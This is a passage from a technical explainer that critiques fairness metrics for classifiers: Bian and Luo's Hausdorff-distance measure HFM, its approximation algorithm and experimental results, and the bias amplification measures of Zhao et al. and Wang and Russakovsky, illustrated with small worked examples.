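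Leaving sex out of the distance has a large effect on the result. If sex were a coordinate with the values 0 and 1, every man would be at least 1 away from every woman, so D could never be zero, no matter how equally the recruiters had treated the two sexes. For the four applicants, D would be √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005 and D_f would be √(1² + 1.005²) = 1.418. HFM would drop from 9.05 to 0.41 for the same model and the same wrong decision.

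The model may still use sex to make its predictions. Two people with otherwise identical features can then receive different predictions, which increases the distance between them by the full difference in outcome.

### The maximal and averaged variants

Bian and colleagues later extended HFM to attributes with more than two values and added a version that depends on everyone in the data. Let mᵢ be the distance from person i to the nearest person outside that person's own group, and n the number of people. Their two distances for one sensitive attribute are then

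maximal distance = the largest mᵢ,

averaged distance = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)/n.

With two groups, the maximal distance is the Hausdorff distance D. Bian and colleagues compute each distance once with labels and once with predictions, and they replace the relative change with a logarithm:

maximal HFM = log(maximal distance with predictions / maximal distance with labels),

averaged HFM = log(averaged distance with predictions / averaged distance with labels).

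They write "log" without a base, but their figures fit base 10. For instance, for race in the Adult census data, they report −0.0414 for the original measure and −0.0185 for the maximal one. The base-10 logarithm of 1 − 0.0414 is −0.018, while the natural logarithm is −0.042.

| Four applicants | Labels | Predictions | Ratio | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal distance | 0.1 | 1.005 | 10.05 | 1.00 |
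| Averaged distance | 0.1 | 0.426 | 4.26 | 0.63 |

With the logarithm, zero still means "no change", and a value of 1 means that the distance has grown tenfold. Increases and decreases by the same factor now get values of equal size. Suppose the recruiters had unfairly rejected Eve and the model hired her, the reverse of the four-applicant example. The original measure would be −0.90, compared with 9.05 for the opposite change, while the maximal HFM would be −1.00, compared with +1.00. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a model that reduces a positive distance to zero gets minus infinity, where the original measure would give −1.

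Bian and colleagues offer both variants because the maximal distance is stricter, representing the largest disparity, while the averaged distance is less affected by noise in the data. For example, in a dataset of 1,000 people, a typing error that adds 5 to one person's nearest distance can raise the maximal distance by 5 but raises the averaged distance by only 0.005.

Averaging also dilutes genuine unfairness. If a minority makes up 1 percent of the people and each member's nearest distance grows by 1, the averaged distance grows by 0.01. The averaged variant is therefore a poor choice for an auditor worried about harm to a small group, unless the audit reports that group's distances separately.

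### Attributes with several values

The averaged and maximal distances compare each person with everyone outside that person's group, not with each other group in turn. Dividing people into finer groups can therefore never raise either distance, because each person keeps all their previous potential counterparts and gains any former group members who are now in a different group. By contrast, the ε in Foulds and colleagues' differential fairness never falls when the groups become finer.

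This can hide a severe disparity. Suppose that applicants from four ethnic groups all have the same features, and that recruiters hired some people from each group and rejected others. Both distances are zero in the labels. A model then hires everybody in two of the groups and nobody in the other two. Each applicant has an identical counterpart with the same outcome in the other group that the model treated the same way, so both distances stay at zero. By Bian and Luo's convention, HFM is also zero. If an auditor compared one favoured group with the other three combined, the rejected applicants would have no counterpart with the same outcome in the favoured group. The distance would rise from 0 to 1, and HFM would be infinite.

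### Several attributes at once

For data with several sensitive attributes, such as sex and race, Bian and colleagues compute the distances for each attribute. The combined maximal distance is the largest of the maximal distances, and the combined averaged distance is the mean of the averaged distances. They then take the logarithm of the ratio of the distance computed with predictions to the distance computed with labels, as before.

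Combining the distances before computing the measure can give a different result from combining the measures themselves. Suppose the maximal distance for race is 2 in both the labels and the predictions, while for sex it rises from 1 to 1.4. The maximal HFM for sex alone is log 1.4 = 0.15. The combined maximal distance is 2 before and after, since race sets it both times, so the combined HFM is zero. If these numbers were averaged distances, the combined ratio would be 1.7/1.5 = 1.13 and the combined HFM 0.05, so the change for sex would appear smaller but still be present. Although the maximal variant is based on the worst case, it misses the added bias here. An auditor should therefore look at each attribute's own value before the combined one.

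Combining attributes in this way also doesn't cover combinations of groups, such as Black women. If all applicants have the same features and a model hires only white women and Black men, each sex and each race contains both outcomes, so every distance in the predictions is zero.

### A stricter distance but not a stricter measure

The maximal distance is never below the averaged distance, as Bian and colleagues note, because the largest of a set of numbers is never below their mean. The maximal HFM can still fall below the averaged HFM, because HFM depends on a ratio of distances. Adding a fifth applicant is enough to make this happen.

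Suppose the test has no upper limit, and add a man, Sam, who scores 2.7 and whom both the recruiters and the model reject. The other four applicants are as before, and the model again wrongly rejects Eve. With the labels, Eve is the woman nearest to Sam, at a distance of √(2² + 1²) = 2.236, while Ann is 2.4 away. With the model's predictions, Eve has the same outcome as Sam, so her distance from him falls to 2.

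| Five applicants | Labels | Predictions | Ratio | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal distance | 2.236 | 2.000 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| Averaged distance | 0.527 | 0.741 | 1.41 | +0.15 |

The averaged variant shows added bias, while the maximal variant shows a reduction. The model made one mistake, which disadvantaged a qualified woman. The maximal distance fell because this mistake brought her closer to an unusual man. A negative value on real data could have a similar cause. Bian and Luo warn that the original measure is highly sensitive to the instances used to compute it. But the maximal distance does not respond to changes among the other people as long as their nearest distances stay below the largest one.

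### Limits on what any model can score

When the labels and predictions are 0 or 1, the features alone put tight limits on the original measure. The derivation is short. Let D_x be the Hausdorff distance between the groups computed from the features only. Adding the outcome to the coordinates adds either 0 or 1 to the squared distance between any two people. The squared distance between the groups therefore lies between D_x² and D_x² + 1, whichever outcomes one uses. Both D² and D_f² lie in this interval, so they differ by at most 1:

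D² − 1 ≤ D_f² ≤ D² + 1.

If D = 2, then D_f must lie between √3 ≈ 1.732 and √5 ≈ 2.236, and the original measure must lie between −0.134 and 0.118, even for a model that hires every man and no woman.

| Distance in the labels, D | Lower limit of D_f/D − 1 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 9.05 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.24 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −0.134 | 0.118 |
| 4 | −0.032 | 0.031 |

The score of 9.05 for the four applicants is the upper limit for D = 0.1, so a model that made one mistake already had the highest possible score. With D = 4 the highest possible score is 0.031, which an auditor could easily mistake for a negligible amount of added bias. This is a practical problem because the distances plotted in Bian's slides lie roughly between 1 and 4.

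The limits also undermine the argument that the maximal variant is strict. If a single mistyped score raises D to 7, every model's score must fall between about −0.01 and 0.01, which makes the measure of added bias almost useless. The limits are looser for the averaged distance. Each person's nearest distance can change by at most 1 when predictions replace labels, so the average can also change by at most 1. An averaged distance of 2 could therefore change by up to 50 percent in either direction.

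HFM values from different datasets are therefore comparable only if their distances are similar. Reporting D and D_f along with the measure would let a reader work out how close a model is to its limit.

### Repeated points

Bian and Luo state that the distance D is zero exactly when the two groups are equal as sets of points. A set does not record how many people share a point, so the groups can still differ in those numbers when D = 0. Their description of such data as "perfectly unbiased" is therefore too strong.

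Suppose 100 men and 100 women all have the same features. Ninety of the men and ten of the women have the label 1 ("hire"), and the rest have the label 0. Everybody then has an identical counterpart of the other sex, so D is zero, although the parity gap is 0.80. The averaged distance is also zero, because it averages every person's distance to the nearest member of the other group, and all of these distances are zero.

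If all 200 applicants in the hiring record have the same features, D is zero for the labels and D_f is zero for all four models, because the same outcomes occur among the men and the women. By Bian and Luo's convention, the measure of added bias is then zero for every model, although Model B doubled the gap and Model D closed it.

If a slightly different model hires 70 men and no women, the hired men have no counterpart with the same outcome, so D_f is 1 and HFM is infinite. If it then hires a single woman, D_f and HFM both return to 0, while the parity gap only falls from 0.70 to 0.69.

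Exact duplicates are common in data with a few yes-or-no features and rare in data with many detailed ones. But a weaker form of the problem remains in any large dataset. If the employer hires many men and few women, most of the hired men may still be close to a hired woman, because the same few women can be the nearest counterparts for all of them. HFM measures whether similar cases with the same outcome exist in the other group, but unlike a rate, it does not measure how common they are.

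### Scaling, coding and the number of features

A distance adds up differences in unlike quantities, such as years of experience and test scores, so it depends on the units. Bian and Luo scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 in their experiments. This gives the features a common range, but the result still depends on the choice of scale.

For the five applicants, scaling the scores so that Tom's 0.2 becomes 0 and Sam's 2.7 becomes 1 shrinks all differences in score by a factor of 2.5, while the difference between "hire" and "reject" stays at 1. D is now 0.96, the distance between Sam and Ann, and D_f is 1.001, the distance between Ben and Eve. The original measure goes from −0.11 without scaling to +0.04 with it, so the model now counts as adding bias instead of reducing it, even though no label or prediction has changed.

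Bian and Luo note that all the usual distance measures are equivalent, in the sense that one is never more than a fixed multiple of another. This equivalence is too weak to preserve the sign of HFM. If the multiples range from 0.4 to 1, as they do when the scores shrink by a factor of 2.5, the ratio D_f/D can change by a factor of up to 2.5 in either direction, which is more than enough to reverse the sign.

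The number of features also matters, because each additional feature can increase the distance between two people, while the outcome never contributes more than 1 to the squared distance. In the Adult data, Bian and colleagues turn 13 features into 98 columns. If each occupation has its own 0-or-1 column, two people with different occupations differ in two columns and are at least √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. A difference in occupation then adds more to the distance than a difference in the outcome, which is whether income is high or low. As the features contribute more of the distance, D grows and the range of possible HFM values narrows.

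Omitting the sensitive attribute has little effect if even one remaining feature closely follows it. Suppose the four applicants' files also record membership of a men's sports club, and both men belong to it. The new column has the value 1 for the men and 0 for the women, exactly like the sex column that Bian and Luo leave out. The original measure falls from 9.05 to 0.41, as it did when sex was included as a coordinate.

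Finally, the outcome enters the distance as a number. With the codes −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the four-applicant example gives D_f = √(0.1² + 2²) = 2.002, and the original measure rises from 9.05 to 19.02. For outcomes with more than two categories, the ApproxBias code treats the category numbers as quantities. If a bank codes "approve" as 1, "refuse" as 2 and "refer to a manager" as 3, approval is twice as far from referral as from refusal. Swapping the last two codes changes the distances without changing any decisions. Comparing two models by HFM is therefore meaningful only if both use the same people, features, scaling and outcome codes.

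## Computing the distance measure and testing it on data

HFM requires the distance from each person to the nearest person in another group, once with the labels and once with the predictions. The direct method checks every pair. The version of the Adult data that Bian and Luo use has 20,380 men and 9,782 women, which makes about 199 million pairs, and each distance combines almost a hundred columns. Doubling both the number of men and the number of women quadruples the number of pairs, so the computing time grows on the order of n², where n is the total number of people.

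Bian and Luo therefore propose an approximation, ApproxDist, which compares each person with only a few likely neighbours.

### How ApproxDist works

1. Draw a random weight for each feature and for the outcome, scaled so that the sizes of the weights add up to 1.
2. Multiply each person's features and outcome by the weights and add up the results. Everyone now has a single number, which is a position on a line.
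3. Sort all the people by position.
4. For each person, take the nearest m₂ members of the other group below that person on the line and the nearest m₂ above. Calculate the full distance to each and keep the smallest.
5. Take the largest of these smallest distances over all people.
6. Repeat the procedure m₁ times with new weights and return the smallest result.

Steps 2 to 5 form a subroutine called AcceleDist. The method relies on the fact that the gap between two people on the line is never larger than the full distance between them, so close neighbours stay close. But people who are far apart can also end up next to each other on the line.

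The four job applicants from the previous section illustrate both cases. Recruiters rejected Tom (test score 0.2) and Ann (0.3) and hired Eve (0.7) and Ben (0.8). The exact distance D between the men and the women is 0.1. The table shows the results of two draws of weights when m₂ is 1.

| Weight of score | Weight of outcome | Order on the line | Estimate of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Tom, Ann, Eve, Ben | 0.1 |
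| 0.7 | −0.3 | Tom, Eve, Ann, Ben | 1.118 |

With the second set of weights, the first woman above Tom is Eve, and there is no woman below him. AcceleDist therefore never compares him with Ann, and his distance comes out as 1.118 instead of 0.1. Ben's distance also comes out as 1.118 instead of 0.1, because AcceleDist compares him only with Ann.

The estimate can be too high but never too low, because a search through only some of the candidates may miss the nearest one but cannot find anyone closer than that. Each person's distance is therefore either correct or too large, and so are the maximum and the average over all people. So ApproxDist returns the smallest of its m₁ results rather than their mean. In the example, the smaller of the two estimates is the exact answer.

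ApproxDist takes the largest distance on each line and then the smallest of these over the lines, so at least one line has to work well for everybody at once. Taking each person's smallest distance over all the lines, and then the largest of these over people, would give a tighter estimate and still never underestimate the distance.

### Time saved

Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, and ApproxDist as a whole takes on the order of m₁ · n · (log n + m₂). Bian and Luo set m₁ to 25, a value they describe as randomly chosen, and m₂ to twice the base-10 logarithm of n, rounded up. For the whole Adult dataset, m₂ is 9, so ApproxDist calculates at most 13.6 million distances instead of 199 million. For the 118 people in their smallest dataset, it calculates up to 29,500 distances, although there are only 3,400 pairs.

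Their timings fit this pattern. They report large savings on Adult and say that direct calculation is perfectly acceptable on small datasets. The plots on a 2024 poster by Bian and Luo have time scales that run to 1,200 seconds for the approximation and 150 seconds for the direct calculation, which suggests that the approximation was sometimes much slower. The scales also suggest that exact values were practical to compute for every dataset they used.

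They also compared ApproxDist with EarlyBreak, an existing algorithm that finds the exact Hausdorff distance without checking every pair. ApproxDist was faster on the Adult data, but EarlyBreak has no approximation error.

### The probability guarantee

Bian and Luo first prove a limit on the chance that a random line reverses the order of two distances. If one man is ten times as far from Ann as another, the chance that the line puts him closer to her is at most about 10 percent. In a large dataset, such reversals can still hide the nearest man. If 1,000 men are ten times as far away as he is, up to 100 of them on average may land closer to Ann than he does, and a search of nine men on each side could miss him. Repeating the search with new lines makes it less likely that every attempt fails.

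The main result gives a minimum probability that ApproxDist returns at most α times the true distance, for a chosen factor α. The probability of failure is roughly

c · (n^(1/(k+1)) / m₂)^m₁,

where k + 1 is the number of features and c depends on how densely the data fill the space. Checking more neighbours lowers this probability, and as long as the bracket is below 1, so does using more lines.

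The proof assumes that the people are spread evenly through the space. Bian and Luo acknowledge that this assumption is strong and cannot be verified directly on real data. For clustered data, the guarantee may be loose or even empty. They argue that the estimate is still an upper bound, and that clustering probably makes it easier to find true neighbours.

The guarantee may be of little use even for evenly spread data. If the Adult data filled 98 dimensions evenly, with about one person in each ball of radius D, everyone would lie within 1.11 · D of the person at the centre, because 30,162^(1/98) is about 1.11. Any member of the other group would then be a nearly correct answer.

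The proof also has a gap, because it covers only the person whose nearest distance sets D, while ApproxDist takes the largest estimate over everyone. In the example, all four applicants have a true nearest distance of 0.1, so Ann can be taken as the person who sets D. With the second set of weights, ApproxDist finds her nearest man correctly, but its estimate of D is still 1.118 because of Tom and Ben.

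### Several attributes

Bian and colleagues adapted ApproxDist to attributes with more than two values. Each person's candidates are now everyone outside that person's group, and AcceleDist returns the sum of the nearest distances as well as the largest, so one search is enough to compute both variants of HFM. Each repetition uses two lines at right angles and keeps the smaller of the two results for each variant. The simpler version with one line remains available for two-valued attributes, according to ApproxBias' *Methodology*, part of the documentation for the authors' software.

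For data with several sensitive attributes, ExtendDist runs ApproxDist once for each attribute. It returns the largest of the maximal distances and the mean of the averaged distances. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of attributes, and Bian and colleagues reduce the waiting time by running the attributes in parallel on three processor cores.

The researchers name attributes with many values as the main limitation. Calculations on the COMPAS data sometimes took as long as those on the much larger Adult data, which they attribute to race having six values in COMPAS and five in Adult. The number of columns may explain this better. After preprocessing, the two versions of the COMPAS data have about 400 and 330 columns, compared with 98 for Adult, so each distance takes three to four times as much arithmetic.

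### Two upper bounds do not bound their ratio

HFM divides one distance by another. If both estimates are too high, their ratio can be too high or too low, depending on which has the larger error.

In the example of the four applicants, this error can make a large increase in bias look like a reduction. Suppose the model wrongly rejects Eve, which makes the exact D_f 1.005 and the original HFM 9.05. With the weights 0.7 and −0.3, AcceleDist computes D_f exactly but still estimates D as 1.118, so the estimated HFM is 1.005/1.118 − 1 = −0.10. Using one line and one neighbour on each side is an extreme setting. More lines make such errors smaller and rarer but do not eliminate them.

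Much smaller errors matter on real data. If D and D_f are both 2, HFM is zero. Overestimating D as 2.10 while estimating D_f correctly changes the maximal HFM to log(2/2.10) = −0.021, which is further from zero than any maximal value in the results below. Errors in the two distances may not cancel, because ApproxBias' sample code estimates the distances in separate runs.

Bian and Luo's main evidence for the approximation is the correlation between approximate and exact distances, which they report in their poster as 0.96 to 0.98. The exact distances range from below 1 to about 4, so this correlation can be high even if individual estimates are off by several percent. The scales on the poster's plots of relative error run to 40 percent or more. An auditor who wants to know the sign of HFM should therefore use exact distances wherever possible.

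### The experiments

The authors used the same five public datasets in both papers.

| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion of firefighters | Race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Sex, age |
| Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 | Race, sex |
| COMPAS, general | 6,167 | Reoffending | Sex, race |
| COMPAS, violent | 4,010 | Violent reoffending | Sex, race |

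The experiments used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had served as the test set. The main learning procedures were bagging, AdaBoost and LightGBM, which combine many simple models, and FairGBM and AdaFair, which do the same while trying to limit unfairness. Some comparisons also included seven other standard types of classifier, among them decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks.

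They compared HFM with several measures of unfairness in predictions. Three of these are absolute differences between groups in the rate of favourable predictions (demographic parity), the true-positive rate (equal opportunity) and the share of favourable predictions that match the label (predictive parity).

**Discriminative risk** is the share of people whose prediction changes when only their sensitive attribute changes. It is always zero for a model that does not receive the attribute, even if the model relies on a substitute such as home address. Bian and Luo say that discriminative risk covers both individual and group fairness. *FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) calls it a measure of individual fairness and uses it to choose which entries in the training data to change.

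**Entropy indices** measure how unevenly a model's errors benefit individuals. Each person's benefit is the prediction minus the label plus 1, so a correct prediction counts as 1, a wrongly favourable one as 2, and a wrongly unfavourable one as 0. In the hiring example, Model B gives ten men a benefit of 2, ten women a benefit of 0, and everyone else a benefit of 1. The Theil index, the best-known entropy index, is 0.069 for this model. It would be the same if the model had wrongly favoured ten women and rejected ten men, because the index does not use group membership.

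**Extended statistical parity** compares each group's favourable rate with the overall rate. Its maximal variant is the largest of these differences. For a single attribute, the averaged variant is, despite its name, the sum of the differences, and with two groups it equals the ordinary parity gap. Model B's overall rate is 0.5, with 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women, so the maximal variant is 0.2 and the averaged variant is 0.4. For several attributes, Bian and colleagues take the largest of the attributes' maximal values and the mean of their averaged values.

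### Testing without a known answer

Nobody knows how much bias each model added, so HFM could not be checked against a correct value. The experiments instead measured how closely HFM correlates with other quantities.

Bian and Luo found that HFM correlated only weakly with performance, though more strongly than equal opportunity or predictive parity did. With several sensitive attributes, Bian and colleagues tested how averaged HFM correlated with the change in performance when those attributes are altered. It had about half the correlation of discriminative risk for changes in accuracy, and a higher one for changes in recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds. They conclude that averaged HFM captures a good part of the bias, and probably does so better than maximal HFM.

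These correlations are weak evidence because the change in accuracy does not measure added bias. A model that uses race to copy biased labels perfectly will lose a lot of accuracy when the race values are altered, yet it has added no bias. A good measure of added bias should be zero for this model, which would weaken the measure's correlation with the change in accuracy. An experiment with a known amount of added bias would be more informative. For instance, researchers could reverse a fixed share of one group's favourable predictions and check whether HFM rises accordingly.

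Bian and Luo also tested HFM as a rule for choosing a model. For each measure of unfairness, they selected the classifier with the lowest value of 0.05 × error rate + 0.95 × unfairness on the training data, then examined its performance on the test data. Choosing by HFM gave the best test accuracy, which they take as a sign that considering both individual and group fairness is useful.

A simpler explanation is that HFM varies little between models. Where it is zero for every model, the error rate alone determines which model is selected. The parity gap varies much more, so it outweighs accuracy. The selected models' parity gaps on the test data, listed in the appendix to the first version of Bian and Luo's paper, support this explanation.

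| | Chosen by accuracy alone | By parity gap | By discriminative risk | By HFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci, race | 0.335 | 0.293 | 0.481 | 0.335 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.155 |
| German Credit, age | 0.151 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Adult, race | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.103 |
| Adult, sex | 0.189 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.185 |
| COMPAS general, sex | 0.143 | 0.021 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
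| COMPAS general, race | 0.101 | 0.017 | 0.117 | 0.101 |

In five of the seven rows, choosing by HFM led to the same or nearly the same gap as choosing by accuracy alone. On German Credit the gap was clearly larger. The zeros there probably come from models that, like Model C, give everyone the same prediction, so they are no great success for the other two rules. Bian and Luo say HFM does worse on fairness because it is meant to ignore bias that a model inherits. Their explanation is reasonable, but a measure with almost no information about bias would produce similar results.

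### The results for LightGBM

Bian and colleagues give detailed results for LightGBM. The figures after "±" are standard deviations over the five test sets.

| | Parity gap | Discriminative risk | Maximal HFM | Averaged HFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci, race | 0.311 | 0.522 | 0.0000 ± 0.0000 | 0.0016 ± 0.0022 |
| German Credit, sex | 0.019 | 0.344 | −0.0026 ± 0.0079 | −0.0075 ± 0.0005 |
| German Credit, age | 0.034 | 0.344 | −0.0021 ± 0.0046 | −0.0073 ± 0.0008 |
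| Adult, race | 0.040 | 0.154 | −0.0185 ± 0.0099 | −0.0170 ± 0.0012 |
| Adult, sex | 0.089 | 0.154 | −0.0033 ± 0.0071 | −0.0073 ± 0.0007 |
| COMPAS general, sex | 0.186 | 0.360 | −0.0017 ± 0.0034 | 0.0051 ± 0.0103 |
| COMPAS general, race | 0.189 | 0.360 | −0.0050 ± 0.0046 | −0.0154 ± 0.0139 |
| COMPAS violent, sex | 0.002 | 0.002 | −0.0054 ± 0.0268 | −0.0560 ± 0.0042 |
| COMPAS violent, race | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.0013 ± 0.0109 | −0.0785 ± 0.0036 |

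The logarithms are base 10, so the averaged value of −0.0170 for race in the Adult data means the distance shrank by about 4 percent.

On the Ricci dataset, the model's predictions matched the labels in 99.6 percent of cases. Its maximal HFM was zero, which is correct by the measure's definition because nearly all of the 0.311 gap was already in the labels. But altering race changed the prediction for about half of the people and lowered accuracy by 52 percentage points. An auditor who saw only the zero would miss both the gap and the model's reliance on race.

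In the Adult data, the gap between the shares of men and women with a high income is about 0.19 in the labels and 0.089 in the model's predictions. The gap shrank by roughly half, while the maximal distance shrank by less than 1 percent. The model's accuracy was 83 percent and its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of positive predictions that are right, was 52 percent. These figures imply that the model predicts a high income for about 10 percent of people, when about 24 percent have one. They also imply that it predicts a high income for roughly 13 percent of men and 4 percent of women, so the women's rate is about 0.3 times the men's, compared with 0.37 in the labels. By this ratio, the model made the disparity slightly worse, although both HFM and the gap show a reduction.

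For sex in the COMPAS data on general reoffending, the maximal variant is −0.0017 and the averaged one is 0.0051. The first would mean that the model reduced bias and the second that it added some. Each standard deviation is about twice the size of its value, so neither result is clearly different from zero, even before allowing for random variation between training runs. The parity gap is 0.186 and the gap in true-positive rates is 0.180, but HFM does not clearly show how much of this disparity the model added.

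On the COMPAS data for violent reoffending, the model's accuracy was 84 percent but its F1 score was about 2 percent, so it almost never predicted violent reoffending. The predictive parity gap for sex confirms how few such predictions it made. The gap's mean of 0.40 and standard deviation of 0.55 are exactly what five test sets produce if the gap is 1 in two of them and 0 in the other three. Although this model is practically useless, averaged HFM shows the largest reductions in bias in the table for it, 12 percent for sex and 17 percent for race.

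### Why so many values are negative

If a model gives everyone the same prediction, the outcome adds nothing to any distance, and each person is as close to the other group as the features allow, so no other model can have a lower HFM on the same data. A model that rarely predicts the less common outcome comes close to this minimum, as on the violent COMPAS data. Bian and colleagues report in an earlier version of their paper that averaged HFM is highly correlated with recall and the F1 score, which fits this explanation.

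Useful models probably lower HFM in a similar way. Suppose recruiters decide borderline cases by tossing a coin, for men and women alike. Many borderline men will then have a different label from the woman most similar to them, which increases the averaged distance. A model trained on these labels cannot predict the coin tosses, so it tends to give similar people the same prediction. This shrinks the distance and makes HFM negative, even though there was no bias to remove. Seven of the nine averaged values in the LightGBM results are negative, and one of the two exceptions is Ricci, where the model reproduced the labels almost exactly.

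This also makes the results for AdaFair harder to interpret. On German Credit, its parity gap and gap in true-positive rates were zero and HFM was negative, but predictive parity and the entropy indices still showed unfairness. Bian and Luo conclude that AdaFair reduced the bias from learning and left some of the bias in the data. A model that predicts good credit for everyone would produce the same pattern. Its predictive parity gap would equal the gap in the labels, and the entropy indices would reflect its errors.

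### A variant for neural networks

Bian and colleagues also tried HFM on the internal representation of a neural network, the list of numbers it computes just before its final output. They hope to extend the measure to images this way. They calculated D from the original features and D_f from the internal representation, and found a higher correlation with the change in accuracy than before. However, these two distances are in different units. If the network's internal numbers were all twice as large, D_f and HFM would grow even if every prediction stayed the same. To measure added bias, both distances would have to use the same representation.

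### The authors' own limits

Bian and Luo leave the many zeros and negative values unexplained. In the version of their paper accepted in June 2026, they acknowledge that HFM may fail to detect discrimination in the data when the learning procedure adds none.

They recommend using HFM together with other measures, such as the entropy indices and discriminative risk, but these would not always reveal inherited disparity. The entropy indices are computed as if the labels were correct, so they are close to zero for a model like the one on Ricci. Discriminative risk is zero for any model that does not receive the sensitive attribute. The parity gaps in the labels and predictions would be a better addition, because they show the inherited disparity directly and which group it favours.

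## Amplified links between groups and labels

HFM needs a distance between people, which is hard to define usefully for photographs. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by counting how often a group and a label occur together. They used two collections of photographs. In imSitu, the source of the earlier cooking example, the labels name the activity and the person doing it. They kept about 60,000 pictures and 212 activities. In COCO, the labels name the objects, and the captions show whether the person is a man or a woman. They kept 66 kinds of object.

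### The 2017 measure

For an activity or object o and a group g, the bias score is the group's share of the people who appear with o:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures that contain both, and the sum runs over all groups. In the training pictures, b(cooking, woman) is 0.67. Zhao and colleagues treat an activity as linked to a group if the score is above 1/|G|, where |G| is the number of groups. For men and women the limit is therefore 0.5. For each linked pair, they subtract the score in the training labels, b*, from the score in the model's predictions for new pictures, b̃. They add up the results and divide by the number of activities or objects, |O|:

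mean amplification = (1/|O|) · Σ (b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)).

The score for women and cooking rises to 0.84 in the predictions, which adds 0.17 to the sum.

This score is a share of the people who have a label, while the demographic parity gap compares shares of each group. In the hiring record, 60 of the 100 people with the label "hire" are men. Model B raises this to 70 out of 100, an amplification of 0.10. The stricter model that hires 30 men and 15 women raises the men's share to 0.67, although it narrows the gap. If the group sizes stay fixed, the 2017 measure rises and falls with the ratio of the groups' hiring rates, not the difference between them. It is undefined for Model C, which hires nobody.

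Zhao and colleagues' model scores the activity and the person together, so it can use one as a clue to the other. On pictures outside the training set, the mean amplification was 0.050 for imSitu and 0.036 for COCO. Amplification appeared in 46 percent of the activities and 66 percent of the objects, and it was stronger where the training data were more lopsided. For those with a bias score above 0.7, the mean was 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects. In one activity, serving, men were 40 percent of the people in the training pictures and 12 percent in the predictions.

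They also proposed a correction that adjusts the predictions for all the test pictures together so that each activity's share of men stays close to its training value. It lowered the mean amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 on the imSitu test pictures and from 0.040 to 0.021 on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Three faults

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) used small invented datasets, including one with three groups, to show where this measure goes wrong.

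| | People | Have the label | Get the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Group 1 has 40 of the 70 labels, a share of 0.57, and it is the only group above one third. It also has 40 of the 70 predictions, so the measured amplification is zero. Yet the model predicts the label for no one in group 2, where it was already rare, and for everyone in group 3. The 2017 measure leaves out negative links, such as the one between group 2 and the label.

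Even with two groups, the size of the score can be misleading. Without group 3, group 1 has 40 of the 50 labels, a share of 0.80. A model that removes the label from the ten people in group 2 who have it raises this share to 1, an amplification of 0.20. A model that gives the label to the ten people in group 1 who lack it raises the share to 50/60, an amplification of 0.03. Both models widen the gap between the groups' rates from 0.60 to 0.80.

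The measure can also link a label to the wrong group if the groups differ in size. Suppose 30 of 90 people in one group have the label, and 20 of 30 in another. The label is twice as common in the small group, but the large group has 30 of the 50 labels, a share of 0.60, so the measure links the label to the large group. Suppose a model then gives the label to everyone in the small group and nobody in the large one. This is the strongest amplification possible, but the score is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60.

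The same thing happens in COCO, where about 71 percent of the people are men. Men are only 56 percent of the people pictured with ovens, so ovens are associated with women relative to the overall share. The 2017 measure links ovens to men because 56 percent is still a majority. The model trained on these pictures strengthened the association with women, and men's share fell by 10 percentage points. The measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

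Finally, the measure mixes two kinds of error, because the model predicts both the object and the person's gender. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 0.70 in the labels to 0.83 in the predictions. The model might have predicted keyboards too often in pictures of men, or predicted men too often in pictures with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked each possibility against the true labels. Among pictures of men, the share with a keyboard fell from 0.0032 to 0.0020, but among pictures with a keyboard, the share of men rose from 0.70 to 0.78. They concluded that the error came from the gender predictions.

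Their figures suggest that the keyboard was a poor example of a male object. If men are about 71 percent of the people in COCO, their 70 percent share among people with keyboards is about what we would expect with no link between keyboards and gender.

### Directional bias amplification

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement gives a separate score for each direction. They call the label that the model should predict the task. For each group a and task t, let y be 1 if the two occur together in the training data more often than they would if they were independent, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a) · P(t). Otherwise y is 0. The score is

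(1/(|A|·|T|)) · Σ [y·Δ + (1 − y)·(−Δ)],

where |A| is the number of groups, |T| is the number of tasks, and the sum runs over all pairs. A rise in a positive link and a fall in a negative one both count as amplification. The change Δ depends on the direction:

- **Attribute-to-task:** Δ = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a), the change in how often people in group a get the label.
- **Task-to-attribute:** Δ = P(â | t) − P(a | t), the change in how often the model assigns people with label t to group a.

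The hat marks a prediction. The term after the bar is always a true label, so each score reflects errors in only one of the two predictions. Unlike the 2017 measure, these scores require true labels for the test pictures.

Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the idea with pictures of 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting. Suppose one model identifies everyone's gender correctly but labels 34 of the women as painting. The women's painting rate rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and the men's stays the same, so the attribute-to-task score is (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.05 and the task-to-attribute score is zero. Another model identifies painting perfectly but labels 34 of the 40 painters as women. Its attribute-to-task score is zero. The women's share of the painters rises by 0.10 and the men's falls by 0.10, which gives a task-to-attribute score of 0.10.

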